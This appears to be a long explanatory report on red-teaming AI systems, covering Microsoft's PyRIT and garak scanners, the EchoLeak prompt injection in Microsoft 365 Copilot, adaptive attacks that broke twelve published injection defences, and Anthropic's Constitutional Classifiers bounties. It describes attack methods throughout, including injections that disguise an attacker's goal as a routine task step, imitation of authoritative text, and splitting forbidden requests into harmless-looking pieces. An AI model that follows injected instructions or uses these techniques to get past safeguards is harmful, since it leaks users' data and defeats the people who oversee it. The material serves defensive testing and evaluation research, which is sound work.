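A commercial product surrounds its model with input filters, databases and other software. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the product, and the product can have flaws outside the model. In another case study, an application that processed video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. This could have let an attacker reach internal resources and gain greater privileges on the system. A jailbreak benchmark would not have found this flaw, because it did not involve the model. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

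The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as white-box methods, and sometimes better. Most commercial systems don't allow white-box access. In one operation, testers used several hand-written prompt injections to get private user data out of an application. Real attackers tend to prefer simple methods, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying those first.

### PyRIT's share of the work

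As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test them entirely by hand, so it developed PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which Microsoft announced in 2024. PyRIT supplies test prompts, rewrites them in different forms, runs automated attacks such as Crescendo and scores the responses. It can also send the same prompt many times, which lets the team estimate how likely a failure is, since a language model may answer differently each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with finding serious weaknesses faster and covering more kinds of risk, but they give no figures for either.

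Microsoft's team still wants people to decide which risks matter most, plan attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. People also have to judge some of the answers. PyRIT can use a language model as the judge, which works well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech. It was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to subject experts. Microsoft has since begun assembling a network of outside specialists for niche areas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

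The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with much less training text. A translated test also keeps its author's idea of what is harmful, which may not suit another country's politics or culture, so the researchers want people from other cultures to help design the tests.

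Some harms are ambiguous even to a person who knows the subject and the language. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user is cold, acceptable or dangerous. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for these cases, which describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms by severity. These guidelines could reduce the kind of disagreement that Anthropic found among its reviewers in 2022. The work is also hard on testers, who have to read a lot of disturbing text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers must be able to stop when they need to.

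This division of labour comes from the team's experience, and nobody tested it in an experiment. It also reflects the models available in 2024. Newer models may judge specialised answers better, but a company would still have to decide which harms it should care about.

### How a scanner works

PyRIT and garak, a free program maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors, can both work as scanners. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) takes its design from Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending them data and analysing what comes back. garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses the responses. A scan has four main parts:

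- **A store of probes:** each probe is a set of prompts, or a program that writes prompts, aimed at a known kind of weakness.
- **A connection to the system under test:** garak calls this a generator, because the system at the other end generates the responses.
- **A judge:** garak's detectors check each response for the failure that the probe was meant to cause.
- **A report:** this lists the number of failures for each probe and keeps a record of the prompts that caused them.

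garak collects five responses to each prompt by default. A result of 840/840 means that all 840 responses were acceptable, which at the default setting corresponds to 168 prompts. One bad response is enough for garak to mark the result as a failure, and it then gives the share of responses that failed. Two scans are comparable only if they use the same settings.

As of December 2026, garak is at version 0.18.0 and has more than 190 probes. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and misinformation among the weaknesses the probes cover. Some probes are adaptive, and garak can test a complete application as well as a bare model.

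Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes three ways to use the tool, now at version 1.2.1: a scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a programming framework for building new tests. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* explains that a tester runs the scanner by choosing a target and a ready-made package of attacks, test prompts and scoring rules. The packages include ones for jailbreaks, leaks, scams and psychological harm. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, lists at least 53 datasets of test prompts, more than 70 ways of rewriting a prompt and six attack strategies. It describes these as building blocks, which a company still has to assemble into a process that can stop a faulty release.

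Some newer products do more of that assembly. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of new features for the automated red-teamer in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The red-teamer is based on PyRIT. Dreadnode's agent takes an objective in plain language, then sets up the attacks, runs them and writes the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts this agent with PyRIT and garak, which a person has to configure.

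### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan means that the judge recognised no response in that run as a failure. It misses several kinds of weakness.

Five responses are too few to catch an attack that works only occasionally. If a prompt succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five responses will be acceptable. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance is 95%. An attacker who can repeat the prompt hundreds of times will probably succeed. The judge may also miss a harmful response, especially on a specialised subject.

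Most of the probes represent known attacks. If a scan only replays fixed prompts, a developer could pass it by training the model on them. Adaptive probes make a scan more demanding, but passing them still doesn't prove that the model is robust. The list of known weaknesses also keeps changing. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the company's list for agents after a year of red teaming.

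A model can pass a test because it is too weak to interpret the attack. In an example on NVIDIA's page, ChatGPT was much more susceptible than an older GPT-3 model to instructions in encoded text. The older model probably could not decode most of the encodings, so its better score would not be a reason to trust it with email. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn testers to consider this kind of limit.

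Scans are more useful for comparison. A team can run the same scan before and after a change to see whether a known weakness has returned, which takes little staff time. A scan that reports a failure is also more informative than a clean one because it gives engineers a prompt and a response to examine, although someone has to check that the failure is real.

### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Outside researchers find some flaws that a company's own testing misses. One was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An email from a stranger could contain an indirect prompt injection that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

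Adir Gruss, co-founder of the start-up Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the company's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions. They reported the flaw privately to Microsoft's Security Response Center in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), they also had a working demonstration. A demonstration helps Microsoft reproduce a flaw, which can be difficult with a language model because the same email may not have the same effect twice.

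On 9 April, Microsoft reserved an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, for the flaw. Lutra Security's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives this date. Gruss said that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw that month but found further problems around it in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before publishing its research on 11 June, the day Microsoft's CVE entry appeared. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

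Gruss called the five months from report to publication very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes it as critical. The rating follows a standard formula for software flaws. EchoLeak scored highly because an attacker could exploit it over the internet without an account, special conditions or any action by the victim, and could obtain highly confidential data. The formula does not include attack success rate as a separate factor. An injection that works once in twenty attempts could therefore receive the same rating as one that nearly always works, although the risk from a single email would be very different.

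Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's repairs included options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, but Copilot may then leave out relevant mail. Gruss regards such measures as stopgaps until developers redesign agents to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may reveal any private information it has received. Adversarial training, another kind of repair, changes the model itself by training it on attacks.

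### Tests that stop a flaw from returning

After a repair, engineers normally add a regression test, which repeats the old attack whenever they change the software. Microsoft says in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) that the lessons of red teaming tend to stay in the report on a single product, and that most teams reproduce incidents and check repairs by hand. RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft built on PyRIT and released in May 2026, turns red-team findings into tests that engineers can rerun.

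The product's engineers write the tests themselves. A test for indirect prompt injection gives the agent a task that involves a poisoned document or email, then checks which tools the agent used and what effects they had. The engineers can run the test after every change and treat a failure like any other bug. RAMPART can also generate hostile text, so a test need not depend on the exact wording of the original attack. This matters because a repair may stop the reported attack but not a close variant.

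Because a model's behaviour varies, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe results. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. This would be a weak standard for a serious leak. If each malicious email has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sends ten has an 89% chance of at least one success. A small number of runs also makes the result unreliable. An agent with a true safety rate of only 75% would still pass a ten-run test at that threshold about 53% of the time.

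Microsoft has used RAMPART on flaws that people reported in its own products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads its AI Red Team, told CyberScoop that RAMPART reduced a week of manual work to hours (*Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*). The work involved reproducing a flaw, finding variants, repairing them and testing again. He did not say how many flaws there were, so the size of the saving is hard to judge, but the tasks are repetitive, and a program could well save time on them.

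### OWASP's eight phases

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose software security guides are widely used, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides red teaming into eight phases, most of which have a counterpart in Microsoft's work or in the history of EchoLeak.

| OWASP phase | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Planning | Microsoft's testers choose the harms to test for |
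| Reconnaissance | Aim spends three months studying Copilot |
| Attack surface mapping | Testers look at filters, databases and outside content as well as the model |
| Exploitation | Testers attack by hand and with PyRIT |
| Persistence | None in the cases described here |
| Impact assessment | Microsoft rates EchoLeak at 9.3 |
| Reporting | Aim reports privately to Microsoft |
| Remediation | Microsoft repairs Copilot on its servers |

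In penetration testing, persistence means keeping access to a system after the first break-in. For an agent, the closest equivalent may be memory poisoning, in which a hostile instruction stays in the agent's long-term memory and affects later conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) includes this among the threats it used to assess PyRIT. A test that starts a new conversation for every prompt would miss memory poisoning.

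OWASP counts repairs as part of red teaming, while Microsoft's red team leaves them to the product teams. The teams still worked in repeated rounds on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, alternating attacks and repairs across many kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend such cycles because a repair can introduce new weaknesses that earlier testing could not have found.

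## Twelve published defences tested by automated attackers and a human competition

Researchers who propose a defence have often tested it by replaying a static set of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported testing twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and breaking all twelve. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Under the adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organisations, and the paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

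### Four kinds of attacker

All the attackers followed the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, but their feedback and costs differed:

- **Gradient methods** use white-box access to calculate each change to the text. This is slow, and the result often gets worse when the method has to turn it back into whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient method against only one defence.
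- **Reinforcement learning** trains the attacking model itself. The attacker made five attempts in a session and saw the system's output and a score after each. It went through 32 sessions on every example, so this method needs many queries as well as training. The scores used token probabilities, and the attacker could read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
- **Search** leaves the attacking model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, after reading the agent's responses and a mark from 1 to 10 from another model. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
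- **People** typed attacks into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and then learned whether they had succeeded. This cost prize money and the participants' time.

Eight of the twelve defences are meant to protect agents against indirect prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested these with a search attack and human attackers on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does ordinary work with tools and an attacker can plant text in something the agent reads. They ran the search attack on 80 scenarios involving office work, team chat and travel. They tested the other four defences with reinforcement learning, and one of those with the gradient method as well.

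### Defences in the prompt

The simplest defences change only the text that the model receives. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed marking outside text so that a model can tell it from instructions. An application can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode it. In their tests at Microsoft, this cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%. All 1,000 test documents carried variations on one simple attack, which told the model to answer with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues chose this attack because its success was easy to check. They warned that an attacker who learned the system message could easily get round delimiters, and recommended the other two methods.

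A second defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. A third, RPO, adds a string that its developers tuned to make jailbreaks fail.

The headline result for Spotlighting is that attack success rose from about 1% of scenarios under a static attack to above 95% under search. But the 1% comes from a test that combined Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting gave little protection even before search raised the success rate to 99%.

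Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences in the prompt mostly preserve an agent's usefulness but do not make it more robust. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's own task. A label showing that a passage came from outside does not indicate whether the step is necessary.

### Training on known attacks

Other defences change the model. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate marked fields and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data. Meta-SecAlign trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the same purpose. Circuit breakers, which Scale AI also tested, defend against jailbreaks.

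*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Its developers had also tried GCG, a gradient method, but Nasr and colleagues consider many such tests too weak because they use little computing power and a method not designed for the defence. Their own search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. Using reinforcement learning, they also broke StruQ and succeeded on every HarmBench behaviour they tried against circuit breakers. Scale AI's human testers, who did not have token probabilities, had succeeded on about half. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% against circuit breakers by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

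The attacker trained by reinforcement learning usually broke these defences by imitating text of higher authority. Nasr and colleagues think that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails because the model learns to resist those attacks but not others of the same kind. Researchers on image recognition had the same problem, and made real progress only when they updated the attacks during training.

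Meta-SecAlign's training raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14, against the original Llama model, to 37. The increase could matter if each query risked discovery, but it would barely slow an attacker who can practise in private.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that reads text entering or leaving the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless text and known attacks.

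PIGuard held up best of the four filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, it stopped every static attack, but the search attack got past it in 71% of scenarios. The other three filters let through between 15% and 28% of the static attacks, and the search attack beat them in at least 90% of scenarios. The search attack had access to each filter's verdict and confidence, which indicated how close an attempt was to getting through.

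Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and did not openly tell the agent to ignore its user. A filter that blocked them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. PIGuard was already blocking ordinary text, and with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Part of PIGuard's better security probably came from removing text that the agent needed.

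### Secret checks

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat while it reads the suspicious text. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has probably changed what the model is doing, and the system rejects it. Its developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some from GCG. Reinforcement learning found texts that redefined the terms of the task, so that the model still repeated the key but switched to a different task. It performed that task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the defence.

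MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the outside text. MELON stopped all the static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 23% still worked on Llama 3.3. A search attack given no information about the defence succeeded in 76% of the Llama scenarios, because some texts happened to work in the first run but not the second. When the attacker was given the design, it searched for such texts deliberately and succeeded in 95%.

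### One static attempt against 800 queries

The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which an attack succeeded. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro completed an ordinary task.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
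| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Some of the increase from the static to the adaptive figures may come from having more tries, since the static attack used one fixed template while the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries. Repetition is unlikely to explain the increase for PIGuard, because a filter that blocks a text once will normally block the same text again. Most successful searches also needed far fewer than 800 queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one.

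On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a static test on that model would give even a useless defence a perfect score. Search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, but only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The drop with Spotlighting is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that defences in the prompt add no robustness, although results varied considerably between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

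### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges across ten models and five defences. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one for each challenge won $200. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. Nasr and colleagues report that participants broke every challenge.

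The search attack had also attempted 29 of the scenarios. People broke all 29, and the search broke 20 (69%). But the human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried some scenarios. Each brought a fresh approach, while the search had a single run without restarts. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99%. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably.

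Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than search, and search beat the other two people. These three were probably more committed than most participants, who chose only a few challenges. Nasr and colleagues warn that effort also varied between scenarios, so the individual scores don't reflect skill alone.

The success rates per submission better reflect what a typical attempt achieved. The paper's appendix lists 30 combinations of a model and a defence, with a median rate of about 3%. The highest rate was 43.7%, and three are listed as 0.0%, which may be rounded down from very rare successes. The rates include submissions from beginners, people who resubmitted the same text, and winners who kept submitting to shorten an attack that already worked, so they are a poor guide to how well the defences work. In 17 of the 30 combinations,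 submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or put in different amounts of effort, than that the defences helped the attackers.

People collectively needed fewer queries than automated search, and the best participant used as few as 50. But each human query takes much more time, because someone has to think of the attack and watch the agent run. A company choosing between the two would want to compare the hours and money each requires, which query counts don't measure.

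The competition's result of 100% against 69% therefore shows only that a large crowd found weaknesses in nine scenarios where one run of an automated search had failed. That is a good reason to keep using human testers, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, but one skilled person did only slightly better than the program.

### Automated judges under attack

A model that judges attacks has much the same weakness as a filter. Both must recognise harmful text, and an attacker who searches long enough may find text that either one misclassifies. Nasr and colleagues warn that this applies to the classifiers in benchmarks such as HarmBench and to those that companies use for moderation.

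Long attacks also magnify the effect of a judge's small errors. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that it will accept at least one of 800 failed attempts on the same scenario. A single wrong acceptance makes the scenario count as broken. An adaptive attacker can raise the chance of a wrong acceptance further, because it keeps whatever scored well and writes more like it.

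Scoring mistakes occur even with agents, whose actions a program can check. In the competition, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle participants' appeals.

### Strong attackers and everyday risk

Few criminals have the resources these attackers had. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the results show only whether someone can break a defence "in principle", because the attackers could see the defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. They add that feedback from human experts helped the automated attacks, but Nasr and colleagues describe a search that found its strategies without human guidance.

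Nasr and colleagues argue that a security test should try as hard as possible to break a defence, because real attackers will write things that no test set contains. Testing a defence only against weak attacks gives its users a false sense of security. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks and so can be useful as part of a larger defence. Judging by their query counts, people with modest means could probably have carried out many of the attacks, although few outsiders would see a filter's confidence score.

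Ma and colleagues tested the objection by building an attacker that needed far fewer resources. It did not know which defence it faced, saw only how many times each injection had worked, and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini still rose from 0% under the static attack to 28.0%. The rate reached 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The models and scenarios differ from those in the earlier study, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 71% that search achieved there. They suggest that everyday risk is well below the worst case on some models, and well above the zero measured in a static test.

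Inside information mattered less than the objection assumes. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the PIGuard filter's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It had begun to write texts that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent.

The user's request made a larger difference. Some requests leave the choice of action to outside content, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard, 54.2% of attacks on such requests succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. Only 24 cases involved these open-ended requests, but the pattern also appeared with other filters. When the user has asked the agent to take its instructions from a document, an attacker doesn't have to make the injection look as much like an instruction.

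Ma and colleagues also object that the twelve defences included none that limit what an agent may do. One such system, CaMeL, writes its plan from the user's request alone and then checks where the details of each action came from. Nasr and colleagues had left such systems out because the plan is fixed before the agent reads any outside text, so most of their chosen attacks could not have worked. They added that these systems suit only some tasks. The AutoDojo results support both points. No attack on CaMeL succeeded with GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. With ROPE, which blocks sensitive actions when their details come from untrusted text, the agent completed 59.6% of tasks and the attack success rate was 4.4%. Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

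### How researchers have tested defences since

Adaptive tests have become more common. *Revisiting JBShield* calls them a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an attacking model that reads each reply and revises its next attempt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for secrets that the developer can list in advance, but it would not stop an agent from paying the wrong account.

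Some comparisons of static and adaptive attacks still use different test cases for each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had looked strong in static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. The researchers measured the static rates on 420 cases, but the adaptive rates on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. This makes the gap look larger than it would on the same cases.

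Systems that limit an agent's actions have had less scrutiny. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that confidence in these systems rests mainly on static benchmarks, as it once did for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent had cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they used a small model and one handwritten attack template, and they say the result is consistent with such systems being harder to break but doesn't prove it.

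A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. In *RAISED* (2026), researchers tried to test a new training method with a reinforcement-learning attacker. Against most of the defended models, the attacker never succeeded, so it had no reward to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks.

Attack success rates depend on the number of attempts allowed, so it is more informative to report results for several numbers of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that some scenarios were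 much harder to break than others.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by November 2026. Attacks that people had written earlier for a public competition also succeeded less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because this was also a static test, it does not show what the same people could do against the newer models.

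Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from sixteen AI agents that share notes and try to improve on one another's best attempts. The attacker had to make the defender model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. A program, rather than a judge model, compared the call with the intended one. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, the attack succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. Against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, it succeeded in 99%. The target actions were mostly harmless, and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so the rates do not measure the risk to users of Google's products.

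Three weaker Gemini models, attacking in the same way, did not break any scenario against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. A developer who had tested with one of them would have reported that an adaptive attack never succeeded. Reports of a success rate therefore have to state both the attacker's strength and the number of queries.

Other researchers may struggle to repeat such tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that most groups keep their attack code private for fear of misuse. They call Prompt Siren the only reproducible public attacker, although Ma and colleagues have also made AutoDojo public. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its product defences switched on, Prompt Siren's attack succeeded in two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of the agent swarm succeeded in six, with no more than 25 queries for each.

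## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: human attackers and the redesign that followed

The prompt-injection filters that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once an attacker adapted to them. Anthropic uses a similar kind of filter against jailbreaks of Claude. Since 2024 it has paid people to adapt their attacks to this filter, and it changed the design after they succeeded.

The filters mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because of what someone without training would need to make such a weapon. The process has many steps, and this person would need detailed help with most of them. The help would also have to be reliable, because they could not check the answers. A jailbreak that works on only one question would help them little, while a universal jailbreak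 would be about as useful as a model with no safeguards.

### Two classifiers trained from written rules

The first system adds two classifiers to Claude, both of them language models. The input classifier checks the user's message, and the output classifier checks Claude's answer as it is being written. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the check doesn't require a finished answer, users can still read the answer while Claude is writing it.

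Training the classifiers starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs then translate and reword them, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also used an automated red-teamer to write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. To limit over-refusal, they added harmless questions from contractors. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

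### The private bounty

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, among them academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants looked for a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the defence was built.

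A model without safeguards first answered each question, and another model turned those answers into a grading rubric that listed the facts a useful answer would contain. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded model's answers. For most of the programme, participants then learned which of their answers had passed and could submit once more.

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and no participant had passing answers to more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

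In most of the best reports, attackers took advantage of the grading. Some asked a vaguer, harmless-sounding version of the question, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many items on the rubric. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. One report seemed to pass on all ten questions, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The flaw was outside the model, like the outdated video software that Microsoft's testers found.

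The choice of questions also mattered. Only four reports passed for the hardest question, while more than 30 passed for the easiest. If all ten questions had been easier, testers might well have found a universal jailbreak.

A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that strict will stop many attacks by accident, so the bounty showed that a very strict filter can resist attackers but left open whether a usable one can.

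Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. By the half-score standard, the participants had found several such techniques.

### A usable version and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computing.

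Anthropic first tested this version with automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks worked on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The test was static, although some of the attacks used techniques that were absent from the training data or were aimed at classifiers in general.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran an adaptive test with human attackers. Anyone could try to pass its eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants, the same number that passed the first level, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak.

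Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the entrant had to feed the model parts of one answer and adapt the technique to several questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful techniques included disguised text, role-play and prompt injection.

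The automated grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a correction would have changed 0.26% of all gradings, and regraded the two people who had stopped just short of the last level.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users had found.

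### Two weaknesses in screening each side separately

Anthropic continued to pay for attacks, offering up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). After that programme ended, Anthropic moved participants on to Claude Opus 4. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is still open, pays up to $35,000 and gives participants free access to the guarded model. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. This keeps working attacks private, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

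*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that the further testing exposed. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier did not recognise and Claude put back together. They could also have Claude disguise its answer. The output classifier saw only the answer, which was sometimes impossible to understand without the question. Both weaknesses arose because the classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately.

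These attacks also made Claude less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal conditions, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, who thought the difference between the two attacks suggested that people could find others that reduced the model's capability less.

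### From one exchange classifier to a cheap first check

The main repair was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It checks the user's message first, then keeps checking while Claude writes. The new classifier improved security but used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

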